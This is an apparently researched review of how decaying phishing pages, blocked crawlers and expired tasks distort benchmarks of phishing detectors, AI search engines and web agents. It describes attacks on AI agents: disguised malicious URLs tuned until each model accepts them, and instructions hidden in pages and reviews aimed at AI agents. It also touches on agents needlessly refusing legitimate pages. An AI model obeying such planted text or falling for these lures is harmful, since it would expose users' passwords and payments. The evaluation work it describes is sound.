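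The phishing URLs were ones that PhishTank listed as online and verified, and the benign URLs came from pages on popular domains. Every five minutes, a program picked an untested URL and gave it to TraceScope and three older detectors at the same time. This rules out the error in the example of agents A and B, because no detector was tested later than the others, when more pages had disappeared.

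A filter first removed URLs that didn't load, but the paper doesn't report how many. Of the 1,000 that passed, 531 were phishing and 469 benign. Zhang and colleagues then dropped 236 for label drift and another 56 because the screenshot showed only a loading screen. That left 241 phishing pages and 467 benign ones, so the test lost 55% of its phishing pages and 0.4% of its benign ones.

Since only two of the 292 dropped pages were benign, at least 234 of the phishing pages had label drift. That is 44% of a set that PhishTank listed as online and that had just passed a check for dead links, so a team relying on that check alone would have kept them all.

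TraceScope caught 78% of the 241 remaining pages, and the best older detector caught 25%. If the 290 dropped pages had stayed in the test under their old labels and TraceScope had flagged none of them, its recall would have been 35%. The same mistake would make a web agent look safer than it is. An agent that failed on 30% of the 241 live pages and none of the dropped ones would have a measured failure rate of only 14% on the full 531.

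Removing the pages with label drift was therefore right, though some of them may have been cloaked rather than gone. Zhang and colleagues also removed the 56 loading screens, to be fair to the older detectors, which judge a page from a single early capture. This made the test easier, though, because a victim who waited a few seconds might well have seen the attack.

TraceScope's results suggest that a score depends heavily on the types of page tested. In a hand-labelled subset, TraceScope caught all 12 pages that requested access to a cryptocurrency wallet or personal data, 74% of the 76 that imitated a brand, and only 2 of the 12 that were behind a CAPTCHA or similar gate. If gates help pages survive by keeping scanners out, the pages still online from an older list will include a larger share of gated ones, which TraceScope missed most often.

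### Eighteen pages that blocked the crawlers

In Zhang and colleagues' pilot, email security analysts forwarded 111 suspicious URLs from their daily work over two weeks. By the time TraceScope visited, 40 of the pages were gone. Of the 71 that still worked, 46 were phishing and 25 were benign. Eighteen of the 71 blocked the automated browser that the older detectors used. The paper reports scores with and without those 18 pages, including F1, which combines precision and recall into one number.

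| Detector | Precision, 53 pages | Precision, all 71 | Recall, 53 pages | Recall, all 71 | F1, 53 pages | F1, all 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceScope | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| PhishIntention | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Phishpedia | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PhishVLM | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The most striking change, the collapse in the older detectors' precision, is probably an artefact of the scoring. The recall figures fit only if 34 of the 53 accessible pages were phishing, so the 18 blocked pages must have been 12 phishing and 6 benign. With or without the blocked pages, PhishIntention caught 5 phishing pages, Phishpedia 3 and PhishVLM 4. Adding the 18 pages gave each detector exactly 6 more false alarms, matching the number of blocked benign pages. The scoring appears to have treated every page a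 detector couldn't open as a missed attack if it was phishing and a false alarm if it was benign.

Another explanation in the paper is that the detectors saw partial pages and misjudged them. The paper also says the detectors effectively treated blocked pages as benign or non-existent. But treating a harmless page as benign is correct, so it would not lower a detector's precision.

These counts also change what the pilot shows about false downtime, because phishing pages blocked the crawler about as often (12 of 46, or 26%) as benign pages did (6 of 25, or 24%). An "access forbidden" error therefore did not indicate a hidden attack.

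Neither version of the scores includes the 40 dead URLs. If all of them had been phishing, TraceScope's recall on everything the analysts sent could have been anywhere from 35% to 81%. Outside researchers can't narrow that range because Zhang and colleagues released their code but not their data.

### From 24,037 URLs to 100

Some URLs drop out before testing starts, when the loss is easy to overlook. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how often seven AI search engines, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Grok, cite malicious websites. They began with 17,225 URLs from PhishTank and 6,812 from two other threat databases, ThreatBook and LevelBlue, and ended with 100.

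The largest cut, from 24,037 URLs to 791, includes the takedowns along with several other losses. Luo and colleagues kept a URL only if its domain had a valid security certificate and the server returned the success code 200. They also removed cloud storage links, URL shorteners, domain marketplaces and sites that did not permit crawling. A deleted page would usually fail the test for code 200, but so would a live page that blocked their crawler. The paper gives no separate counts for these losses, so the 97% loss can't be used as a takedown rate.

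The next cut, from 791 to 325, came mostly from choices about what to study. A language model wrote five keywords for each page, and the team dropped pages with keywords such as "redirect" or "loading". Some of these pages may have been dead or cloaked. The team then manually removed harmless domains on which a hacker had planted a page, along with any sites it could not confirm as harmful. This step would have removed the Wrenpost page on the florist's website even if it was still stealing passwords. Finally, the team randomly sampled 100 of the 325 pages, so the other 225 were not lost to decay.

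The filters also changed the mix of sources. They kept 2% of the PhishTank URLs but 12% of those from ThreatBook, whose share of the list rose from 10% to 37%. Any score from the final 100 applies to sites that have their own domain and a valid certificate and that stayed online long enough to pass the checks.

Luo and colleagues then based their queries on those sites, searching for each page's five keywords on every engine, for a total of 700 searches. In 24% of them the answer cited a malicious site without a warning, and in another 10% it cited one with a warning or pointed to the genuine site. These rates apply to searches on subjects that a known malicious site already covers. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, used 55,936 queries built mainly from trending topics and related questions. Security vendors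 flagged between 0.23% and 0.34% of the domains that the AI engines cited. The figures aren't directly comparable because the studies count different things, answers in the first and domains in the second, but the gap is a reason not to read 24%, or the combined 34%, as an ordinary user's risk.

A second experiment shows how much the treatment of missing pages can change a result. Luo and colleagues took malicious URLs that an engine had listed among its sources without citing them in the answer, and asked the engine about each URL directly. Grok cited 48 of 57 and failed to open eight of the others. The paper excludes those eight, which raises the citation rate from 84% to 98%.

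For two other engines, the choice of denominator reverses the ranking. Doubao cited 13 of all 19 URLs (68%) and TextCortex 21 of all 29 (72%), so Doubao looks slightly safer. Excluding the URLs that the engines failed to open raises the rates to 13 of 15 (87%) for Doubao and 21 of 28 (75%) for TextCortex, so TextCortex looks safer. The samples are too small to settle which engine is safer, and it isn't clear which denominator is right. Some of the pages may have disappeared, but an engine can also fail to open a page that still exists. Kimi, another of the engines, rejected certain addresses that began with "https://" but opened the same addresses without it.

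Missing pages can also make a search engine look riskier than it is. An engine that keeps its own copies of pages may cite a phishing site that has already been taken down. The study would count that as a risky answer, though a user who clicked the link would find nothing there. Luo and colleagues limited this problem by finishing their experiments within five days. They published their search queries but withheld the malicious URLs to avoid helping criminals, so another team can repeat the searches but can't check the original pages.

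### A vendor's test of AI browsers

LayerX, a company that sells browser security software, published a much simpler test in 2025. It opened the 100 most recent phishing attacks listed on sites such as OpenPhish and PhishTank in five browsers and counted how many each blocked. Microsoft Edge blocked 54%, Google Chrome 47% and the AI browser Dia 46%. Two other AI browsers, Perplexity's Comet and Genspark, blocked 7% each. LayerX's own product scored 98%.

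Nobody can rerun this test, because LayerX published neither the URLs nor the times of its visits. It says the pages were active but doesn't explain how it checked. A blocklist can block an address even after its page is gone. If some pages were dead, Chrome would have received credit for blocking a threat that no longer existed, while a browser without a blocklist would have received no credit for showing an error.

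The gap of 40 percentage points between Chrome and Comet is still far too large to be due to chance, and LayerX offers a plausible cause. Neither Comet nor Genspark showed the red warning page that Google's list triggers, and their few blocks came from faulty security certificates. LayerX's counts don't support its claim that users of the two browsers are "up to 85% more" exposed. They let through 93 pages to Chrome's 53, which is 75% more. The 85% seems to be the drop in pages blocked, from 47 to 7.

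In October 2025, LayerX reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser had stopped 5.8% of 103 attacks, compared with 53% for Edge and 47% for Chrome. It described this as the same test but did not make clear whether it had retested Edge and Chrome. If it hadn't, Atlas faced at least some different pages. iTnews' *Researchers find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas agentic browser* also misreported the 97 attacks that got through as 97%, when 97 of 103 is 94%.

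The *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025), from the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, tested browsers and antivirus products on 250 phishing URLs in early November. Chrome blocked 41% and Edge 65%. LayerX used 100 pages, and with samples of these sizes, chance alone could produce a gap of about 11 points between the two tests of the same browser, so neither score clearly contradicts LayerX's. But Edge's lead over Chrome was 7 points in LayerX's test and 24 in AV-Comparatives', and no one can find out why without LayerX's URLs.

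AV-Comparatives ran four rounds in 2025, each with 250 URLs, and some of the scores moved a long way. These are the shares blocked by a selection of the products:

| Product | January | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | 70% | 63% | 50% | 41% |
| Microsoft Edge | 73% | 71% | 68% | 65% |
| Mozilla Firefox | 70% | 72% | 76% | 74% |
| Opera | 45% | 53% | 72% | 74% |
| K7 Total Security | 66% | 58% | 53% | 47% |
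| Dr. Web Security Space | 52% | 45% | 41% | 38% |
| Norton Antivirus Plus | 95% | 94% | 94% | 95% |

Chrome's drop in score doesn't necessarily mean its protection got much worse, because Firefox relies on the same Google list and its score rose slightly. Harder pages can't fully explain the drop either, since Opera improved by 29 points. The results must reflect some mixture of changes in the pages, the products and the way each browser uses its list, but we can't separate these causes from the scores alone.

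The decline doesn't seem to have lasted either. *Microsoft Edge* (2026), a weak source because it is an anonymous blog post, reports that Chrome scored 72% in AV-Comparatives' January 2026 round. *NordVPN's Next-Gen Antivirus scores 94% in independent phishing and malware testing*, from Tom's Guide, reports 70% for K7 and 57% for Dr. Web in August 2026, well above their scores from the previous November.

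### Blocking an address and recognising an attack

LayerX tested only the browsers' blocking, so its figures don't measure how gullible the AI in each browser is. A browser with a known-bad list checks an address against earlier reports and blocks a match before the page loads. The AI can recognize a bad page only later, when it reads the page and decides whether to go on. Comet let 93 pages load, but LayerX did not test whether Comet's AI would have typed a password into any of them.

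A web agent in an ordinary browser may benefit from both. If the list blocks a share b of the live pages, and the agent fails on a share p of those that get through, the failure rate over the whole test list is

S × (1 − b) × p

when the team counts dead pages as safe. Dropping the dead pages removes S but leaves b, which usually rises as a page gets older and more people report it.

NSS Labs, another testing company, measured this rise in 2020 by retrying the same phishing URLs every six hours for a week. Edge blocked 89.2% within the first day and 94.9% by the end of the week, while Chrome went from 83.7% to 86.7%. The share of pages that got past Edge fell by half. An agent using Edge that failed on 40% of the pages it saw would fail on 4.3% of all the pages tested on the first day and 2.0% a week later, even if every page stayed online and the model never changed.

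However, older URLs don't always raise a blocklist's score. In *Q2 2021 Web Browsers vs. Phishing* (2021), CyberRatings found that Edge blocked 93.5% of brand-new phishing URLs and 92.3% overall. The effect also depends on how quickly the list adds new URLs. Safe Browsing missed most of the URLs in Lee and colleagues' 2025 data.

A page's age does not automatically affect whether a model recognizes it as dangerous. A model that judges a page by its content and address gets no help from other people's reports, unless it looks them up or learned about the page in training. A team that wants to measure recognition therefore has to turn the blocklist off or record which pages it blocked. AV-Comparatives disabled Safe Browsing in Chrome when it tested antivirus products, so that pages Google caught did not count towards the products' scores.

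## How fast do agent benchmarks on ordinary websites go out of date?

Ordinary websites change far more slowly than phishing pages, but benchmark tasks on them can still stop working within months. This affects safety results because these tasks supply the harmless controls that stop an agent from scoring well by refusing everything, and because many attacks happen on legitimate sites. Criminals may plant a page there, as they did on the florist's site in the Wrenpost example, or post a product review that contains instructions for any AI agent that reads it.

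Tests on ordinary tasks also measure how much useful work a cautious agent still completes. Yuan and colleagues cite ST-WebAgentBench, which adds safety rules to WebArena's simulated sites. Agents completed 24.3% of its tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. On live sites, a redesigned checkout could lower both figures even if the agent stayed the same.

A website used as a harmless control can become malicious. If a small shop lets its domain lapse and a scammer buys it, a benchmark that still lists the shop as harmless will penalise an agent for refusing to enter a card number there.

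### How quickly ordinary pages disappear

*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, is the usual baseline for link rot. The researchers sampled about 91,000 pages from each year from 2013 to 2023, using Common Crawl, a nonprofit that keeps a large archive of the web. By October 2023, 25% of all the sampled pages were gone. The loss was 38% for pages from 2013, 22% for 2021, 15% for 2022 and 8% for 2023. Since the researchers used spring crawls where they could, the 8% is roughly the loss over six months. By comparison, on the illustrative curve for phishing pages, 99% are gone after 30 days.

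These estimates are cautious. Because many sites block automated visitors, Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as gone only if it gave no valid response or returned one of nine error codes they considered definitive. They also did not measure content drift, so a page that loaded with entirely different text counted as accessible. Nearly two thirds of the missing pages were on websites that otherwise still worked, so a working site is weak evidence that a particular page still exists.

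The newest analysis, the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), mostly reuses Pew's data to see how many dead pages the Wayback Machine had saved. Of 5.4 million addresses, 26% were dead, including 16% that the archive had saved and about 10% that were lost altogether. (The post's opening summary gives the saved share as about 15% of the *dead* pages, but by these figures it is around 60%.) The Internet Archive also checked 88,000 outside links from *New York Times* pages published in 2013 and found 40% dead, close to Pew's 38% for that year.

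Estimates of link rot vary widely between samples. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), a study of 27.3 million archived addresses, notes that the marketing software company Ahrefs found 66% of links from 2013 dead, nearly double Pew's figure. A general rate of link rot therefore can't predict how long a particular benchmark's pages will last. A benchmark task can also stop working while all its pages still load, for example if a travel site removes a filter the task depends on.

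### When tasks expire

The best-documented case is Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of over 2,000 tasks on 137 websites. About a year after its release, Pan, Kong and colleagues (*WebCanvas*, 2024) tried 780 of the tasks on the live sites and found that 96 (12%) no longer worked. They had already left out every task that mentioned a specific date or time, so the share across all tasks was probably higher. They discarded another 142 tasks for faults unrelated to age, either ambiguous wording or steps that were hard to score.

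The remaining 542 tasks became a live benchmark, Mind2Web-Live. Over three months, Pan and colleagues had to delete 7 expired tasks and re-record 11 whose steps had changed. Those 18 tasks were 3.3% of the benchmark, which would be roughly 13% a year at the same pace.

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure. They checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were either invalid or had outdated reference trajectories, the recorded steps that show how to do the task. Yuan and colleagues later described this as nearly half the tasks becoming outdated within two years. That period fits the publication dates, but "outdated" here includes tasks that a user may still be able to complete even though the recorded steps no longer work. The 47% also seems to include tasks whose dates had passed, which Pan and colleagues excluded. The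 two studies therefore suggest that about one in eight undated tasks became impossible in the first year and that nearly half of all tasks needed some repair by the second, not that expiry rose from 12% to 47% in a year.

Mind2Web scores agents on saved pages, so task expiry doesn't change its published scores. Expiry matters when a team runs the tasks on live sites, or when a reader takes a score from the saved pages as evidence of how well an agent would do on today's web.

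The expiry of ordinary tasks matters more when a benchmark also includes phishing pages, because dead phishing pages make an agent look safer while expired tasks make it look less capable. Suppose an agent falls for 40% of live phishing pages and completes 80% of ordinary tasks. A year later, a team reruns the same list and counts dead phishing pages as safe. Nearly all of the phishing pages are gone, so the deception rate is close to zero. If 12% of the ordinary tasks have expired, the completion rate falls to about 70%. The agent hasn't changed, but it now seems to avoid scams and get less done, as a developer might expect after making an agent more cautious.

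### Judging the same answers a month later

A live score may change because the web changed, the agent changed, or both. *EverydayBench* reports two experiments that help to separate these causes. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a bag under $75 that is suitable for a full day's backpacking. Many products might qualify, so there is no single correct answer. A language model judge checks the agent's claims against the current versions of the pages the agent cites, then scores each part of the answer from 1 to 5.

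In the first experiment, the rejudging of fixed outputs mentioned earlier, the mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The judge's inconsistency is too small to explain this 7.6-point drop. When the developers judged another fixed set of outputs five times, the scores ranged only from 85.52% to 86.26%. The score probably fell because prices, availability and other details had changed on the cited pages.

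The drop only approximates how much had changed. When the developers deliberately altered values in the agents' claims, the judge caught 86% of the errors, so it probably missed some outdated claims. It also wrongly flagged 12% of unaltered claims. If a cited page wouldn't load, the judge treated the claim as unverified, which could lower the score even if the claim was still true.

In the second experiment, three agents running on Codex, OpenAI's agent software, did all the tasks from scratch on dates 30 days apart. The developers judged the agents' answers together at each date. This time the scores showed no systematic decline, and the agents' ranking did not change.

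| What the developers compared | What could differ | Result after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The same outputs, judged at both dates | The web | Mean score fell from 68.98% to 61.42% |
| New outputs from the same agents, judged when new | The web and the agents' choices | No systematic decline, same ranking |

Many old answers had become worse because the web had changed, but the tasks were still about as hard as before for an agent that could read the current pages. The developers might have concluded that the web had barely changed if they had looked only at the fresh runs, or that the benchmark was getting harder if they had looked only at the old outputs.

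The results also mean that a fair comparison between agents requires judging their answers after the same delay. If a team judges one agent's answers on the day they were produced and another's a month later, the second agent could lose several points because of the delay.

Rejudging is less suitable for most security tests, because an agent's action does not become safe when the page changes. If an agent typed a password into the Wrenpost page, a judge that visited the address a month later would find a page about tulips and might wrongly mark the action as safe.

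### One benchmark, several task lists

Once a benchmark's tasks start to expire, each team that uses it has to decide what to do with them. Teams have made this decision separately for WebVoyager, which its creators have not maintained. The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking.com and Google Flights. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people audit every task and examined how other teams had run the benchmark.

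They list 11 shortcomings. Some would exist even if the web never changed. For example, about 15% of the tasks ask for facts that a language model may already know or could find with a simple search, and phrases such as "highly rated" leave the success criteria open to interpretation. Other shortcomings appear as time passes. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed, and some ask what is open "now", so the answer depends on when the test runs.

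Teams removed or rewrote different tasks, which is the most serious problem for comparing their results. The table uses the audit's figures, except in the last column, which counts every removed task as a failure.

| Agent | Tasks used | Tasks removed | Reported success | Success on all 643 if removed tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 588 | 55 | 89% | 81.4% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 8 | 85.8% | 84.7% |
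| Convergence | 640 | 3 | 82% | 81.6% |
| Agent-E with automatic checking | 643 | 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Operator | unknown | unknown | 87% | cannot be calculated |

Browser Use leads Skyvern by 3 points in the reported scores but trails it by 3 in the last column. The last column gives a lower limit, not a corrected score, because no agent could have completed a task that had become truly impossible. But Akkil and colleagues found that many of the 55 tasks Browser Use called "impossible" were only difficult, and removing difficult tasks raises a score.

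Rewriting tasks has a similar effect. One WebVoyager task asks for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, and Skyvern's team changed this to at least 4.5 stars. Akkil and colleagues point out that a recipe with a perfect rating is much harder to find and often requires going through several pages of search results. Such changes don't affect the task count, so two teams that both report 635 tasks may have run different tests.

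Even updating a date can change how hard a task is. Many teams do not explain how they updated their dates, but one added eight months to every old date. On a booking site with a calendar that shows one month at a time, reaching a date eight months away may take eight clicks, and the agent can make a mistake at each one. Akkil and colleagues' revised benchmark instead uses a formula that always sets the start date of a hotel search 20 days after the test, so the date stays valid and the number of clicks stays about the same.

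Later teams can also inherit these decisions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also tested on 588 WebVoyager tasks in *RMSWeb*, a paper on training smaller web agents. They say that their list is based on Browser Use and that the 55 excluded tasks were outdated and could not be fixed by changing the dates. If these are the same 55, as seems likely, another team has adopted a choice that Akkil and colleagues criticised as subjective. Liu and colleagues also compare their results with those of agents tested on a different subset of 595 tasks, though they note that the protocols differ.

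Broken tasks need repair, because a task that nobody can complete measures nothing. But each separate repair creates a slightly different test under the same name. Akkil and colleagues suggest removing a broken task for everyone and recalculating all earlier scores without it. This requires results for individual tasks, which many teams don't publish.

The audit has a conflict of interest, since most of its authors work for Emergence AI, the company behind Agent-E. In its best-known result, OpenAI's Operator had a success rate of 68.6% on the revised benchmark, well below the 87% that OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. But Akkil and colleagues had removed easy tasks, added harder ones and required the agent to stay on a named website, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI's figure was wrong for the tasks OpenAI used.

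Xue and colleagues responded to the same problems by building a live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. They kept 167 of the original Mind2Web tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones. They promise to replace expired tasks with others of similar difficulty.

Browser Use completed only 30% of these tasks in 2025, and Operator completed 61%. The gap between these results and their WebVoyager scores reflects the choice of tasks more than decay. A very simple agent that ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of those on the new benchmark.

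### Sites that block automated visitors

Legitimate websites also turn agents away. Many use CAPTCHAs or limit how fast visitors can load pages, and they may do so on one visit but not the next. WebVoyager tried to leave out sites with CAPTCHAs, but Akkil and colleagues report that two of its sites, Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary, now sometimes show CAPTCHAs or refuse access. The researchers expect such restrictions to increase as web agents become more common.

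Teams deal with blocked visits in different ways. The Agent-E team counted a CAPTCHA as a failure. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection. Akkil and colleagues let a person solve the CAPTCHA if the task depended on that site, and allowed a retry if the failure clearly came from outside the agent. The same agent behavior could get a different score under each of these rules. Several other teams do not explain what they did.

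Small technical details can also affect scores. Liu and colleagues found that Cambridge Dictionary's defences reacted to the custom label their browser used to identify itself, so they ran the site's 43 tasks separately without the label and added the results back in. Those tasks make up 7.3% of the 588 in total, so a complete block could have lowered an agent's score by up to 7.3 points. The two fully trained models they tested, one smaller and one larger, scored only 1.25 points apart.

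Blocking can make a safety benchmark's harmless control useless. If the genuine Wrenpost site shows an agent a CAPTCHA, the agent may stop and ask the user for help. That could be the right behaviour, but a rule that checks only whether the agent rebooked the parcel would record the agent as overcautious or incapable. A team that looks only at the final result can't tell whether the agent mistook the site for a scam or was blocked from using it.

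Leaving out the sites that block agents avoids this problem but makes the controls less realistic. Pan and colleagues also avoided tasks that involve logging in, giving personal information or doing anything irreversible. These precautions are reasonable on real websites, but most scams imitate logins and payments. A benchmark built this way can show that an agent can find recipes and store locations, but it provides little evidence on whether the agent would use a genuine payment page and refuse a fake one.

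### Does a stable ranking make up for a changing score?

The argument for testing on live websites despite this instability is that the websites people use change too. An agent that works only on the version of a shop's website it saw in training is not much use, and a test on saved pages may not reveal that. Xue and colleagues also note that an agent on saved pages can only follow the recorded route, so the test may penalise it for finding another way to complete the task.

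Pan and colleagues found some evidence that tests on saved pages and on live websites can rank models differently. They compared models on 40 tasks, first on saved pages and then on the live web. MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's saved pages in 2023, got 44% of individual steps right on saved pages, compared with 28% for GPT-4. On the live sites, MindAct reached only 26% of the required milestones, while GPT-4 reached 41%. However, the two tests used different measures, and MindAct had an advantage on saved pages because it had trained on similar ones. The models also completed nearly the same number of whole tasks on the live web, three for MindAct and four for GPT-4. The result is a good reason not to rely on saved pages alone, but it doesn't show how much changes to the websites contributed to MindAct's weaker live performance.

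Supporters of live testing can also point to the stable rankings in EverydayBench. If agents keep the same order from month to month, a buyer can still choose the better one even if the scores drift. The argument is fair when a team tests all the agents at the same time and in the same way. Liu and colleagues tested their own models this way because they expected absolute scores to change as the sites changed.

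But the evidence for stable rankings is thin. It comes from three agents that used the same software and were tested 30 days apart, and the gaps between their scores were large compared with run-to-run changes. Many agents score much closer together. On the main EverydayBench leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passed 38 of the 77 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 37. Rankings on individual tasks were also less stable than the overall order. The developers report that 299 of 342 pairwise comparisons (87.4%) came out the same way both times. Three agents on 77 tasks make only 231 pairs, so the 342 must include other comparisons, and the percentage is best treated as approximate.

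A ranking of agents is most likely to stay the same when a change to the web affects every agent about equally, as when a page is removed. A new bot check, however, may block one agent's browser and let another's through. A change like Cambridge Dictionary's reaction to one browser label could reverse a close ranking.

Stable rankings within one study also don't make its scores comparable with those from other studies. Princeton University's leaderboard page *Online Mind2Web* gives Claude Sonnet 4 at most 40% on that benchmark, while Liu and colleagues cite another paper's score of 67.7% for the same model. The second figure covers 291 of the 300 tasks, but nine missing tasks can't account for a gap of nearly 28 points. The agent software, the judge and the test dates may all have differed. Different agent software apparently explains why GPT-5 has two scores on the Princeton leaderboard,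 42% and 32%.

OSU NLP, a research group at Ohio State University, runs the benchmark's official leaderboard and tries to reduce these differences. Its rules require every agent to start from the specified website, and automatic judging to use the same model for every agent. The group also publishes human verdicts for individual tasks, so a later team that can run only 250 of the tasks can compare its agent with earlier ones on those 250. This removes the effect of different task lists, but not the effect of changes to the websites between the two tests.

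Even a stable ranking would leave many safety questions unanswered. A bank deciding whether to let an agent make payments needs to know how often the agent will be deceived, as well as whether a rival would do worse. If only a tenth of the scam pages in a test still work, and the testers count the dead ones as safe, the ranking of the two agents will be correct but both measured deception rates will be ten times too low.

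## What survives when a malicious page is saved?

A saved copy of a malicious page keeps what the attacker's server sent during one visit, but not the server itself. The copy is enough to test whether an agent recognises the page as malicious, but often not enough to test what the agent does next. Teams can save anything from just the page's address to a recording of a whole browsing session. The more they save, the further an agent can get before it needs something the copy lacks.

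### The address alone

Web addresses are easy to save, and link rot does not affect a test that never opens them. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 61,845 disguised addresses built from the domains of real malicious sites on public blocklists. Whoever controls a domain can choose the text before it (the subdomain) and after it (the path and parameters). The researchers filled these spaces with reassuring phrases, such as "this-is-a-popular-food-delivery-service", or with the names of well-known sites.

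In a test of 12 language models across ten scenarios, including parcel tracking and job search, each model received a short message recommending a link, along with a warning about possible attacks. A model failed if its written answer accepted the link. The models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the links.

These scores come from 21 websites, which make 3,150 different addresses, or about 5% of the benchmark's total. If a model accepted 10% or fewer of the addresses in a scenario, the researchers rewrote the disguises until more of them worked on that model. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average acceptance rate from 14% to 33%. The researchers left the addresses unchanged for models that had already accepted more than 10% in every scenario. The final scores show how often an attacker can succeed by adapting to each model, but they are not a fair ranking, because the models were not all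 given the same test.

The scores also leave out legitimate addresses, so a model that rejected every link would look perfectly safe. They don't measure what an agent would do on the page either. After accepting the Wrenpost link, it might stop at the password form or type the password. Kong and colleagues sent one agent to three of the sites, after checking that these contained only advertisements. The agent opened all three, which shows that disguised addresses work in a browser but not that the agent would fall for a scam there.

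Label drift remains a problem even if nobody opens the addresses. One of the benchmark's seven categories consists of legitimate websites that criminals hacked, and the sites' owners may have cleaned them up since.

### A screenshot

A screenshot shows what a visitor would have seen at one moment. Some agents see only screenshots, including the one Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2025) built for *WARC-Bench* to test models on small web tasks. For such an agent, a screenshot of the Wrenpost login is a realistic view of one step. A team can check whether the agent would next choose the password field or warn the user.

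A screenshot can't respond to a click, so the test ends there. Agents that read HTML or an accessibility tree can't use a screenshot at all. It also omits any instructions for AI agents that attackers have hidden in the page's code. Cropping out the address bar removes what may be the only visible difference between the fake courier page and the real one. The timing of the screenshot matters too, as the 56 loading screens in TraceScope's test showed.

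### The HTML

Saved HTML keeps the page's text, links and form fields, including parts a visitor can't see. An agent can read the page and fill in the form, and the test software can intercept the submission. Researchers can therefore test whether the agent gives up a password, but not what it does after the criminals' server replies.

PhreshPhish, a dataset for phishing detectors, shows how much work goes into a good collection of saved pages. A benchmark for web agents would face the same problems. Dalton and colleagues collected pages between July 2024 and December 2025, taking phishing addresses from three feeds and harmless ones mostly from the anonymised browsing of over six million users. They loaded every page in a full Chrome browser because many sites send a nearly empty file and then build the visible page with scripts. They also varied their machines' internet addresses and browser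 identities to get past cloaking.

Some captures still failed, so the team removed pages with titles such as "forbidden", then grouped the rest by similarity. Starting with the largest groups, a person inspected one page from each and applied the same verdict to the pages most like it. This typically took one to three hours. Just under 1% of the phishing pages were rejected in a further inspection of the finished dataset.

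The split between training and test pages also matters because criminals reuse phishing kits. A random split would put near-copies of the same page on both sides, and a detector could score well by recognising them. Dalton and colleagues tested only on pages collected after the training period, and dropped any whose HTML closely resembled a training page. They also removed near-duplicates within the test set. An agent benchmark needs this last step even if it involves no training, because 50 pages made with one kit are closer to one test item than to 50.

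Finally, the benchmark varies the share of phishing. Many test sets are half phishing, but real users see far more harmless pages, and those are where false alarms come from. If b is the share of pages that are phishing, R the share of phishing that a detector catches, and F the share of harmless pages that it wrongly flags, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

When 24% of the pages were phishing, Dalton and colleagues' best detector caught 90% of the phishing pages, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.7% of legitimate pages. If only 0.05% of pages are phishing, the calculated share of correct alarms falls to about 6%. The measured share was 9%, averaged over hundreds of small samples.

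The same arithmetic applies to web agents. Suppose an agent wrongly abandons 1% of legitimate pages, and one page in 2,000 is phishing. The agent will refuse about 20 legitimate pages for every phishing page it meets, and its user may well switch off its warnings. A deception rate alone doesn't measure these needless refusals.

A saved HTML file often depends on images, style sheets and scripts stored elsewhere. When a tester opens the file, the browser requests these again, and some may have disappeared. If the Wrenpost page has lost its logo and layout, an agent may distrust it for that reason, although victims would have seen the page intact.

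### A recording of network traffic

A browser loads a page by sending separate requests for its HTML, scripts, images and data. HAR and WARC files, the two common recording formats, store these requests and the servers' responses. To replay the page, the tester connects a browser to a program that answers requests from the file instead of the internet. The page's scripts run again, so menus open and forms check what the agent types, but no data reaches the criminals.

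In *Web Execution Bundles*, Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (2025) measured how closely such replays match the original visit. They recorded about 8,000 popular websites and counted how many times each site's scripts called certain browser functions, such as those that change a page's appearance. In the replays, only 54% of these counts matched the original visit, and about 42% were lower. The average difference per site was between 13% and 14%.

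A page can make fewer calls without looking any different, so this does not mean nearly half of the sites broke. Part of the gap came from content that needs a live server. One advertisement stayed a static logo because the replay could not contact the advertising company. Sites that used Cloudflare's bot protection also tended to make fewer calls, probably because the check needs a real-time exchange with Cloudflare's servers. Attackers hide phishing pages behind similar checks, so a replay could get stuck before it shows the attack.

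Older recordings may do worse than those in this experiment, which used the same browser for recording and replay. Chromium, the software behind Chrome, stopped loading insecure scripts on secure pages after 2015. A page archived before then may therefore behave differently in a modern browser, even if the recording is complete.

Hantke and colleagues propose a richer format that also logs everything the page did during the visit. Its counts matched the original 93% of the time. The log can show, for example, which script read the password field. But it only records a past visit, so an agent can't interact with the page and make a different choice.

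### The button that nobody pressed

A recorder can also keep running while a person or an agent works through a site, so the file includes the later pages. TraceScope's agent gathers evidence from suspicious sites in a similar way. Srivastava and colleagues show that agents can act inside such recordings. Their benchmark has 438 tasks, such as choosing a date in a calendar or changing a cell in a spreadsheet, and code checks whether the agent reached the right result. The best model completed 64.8% of the 200 test tasks, all of which use recordings of real websites.

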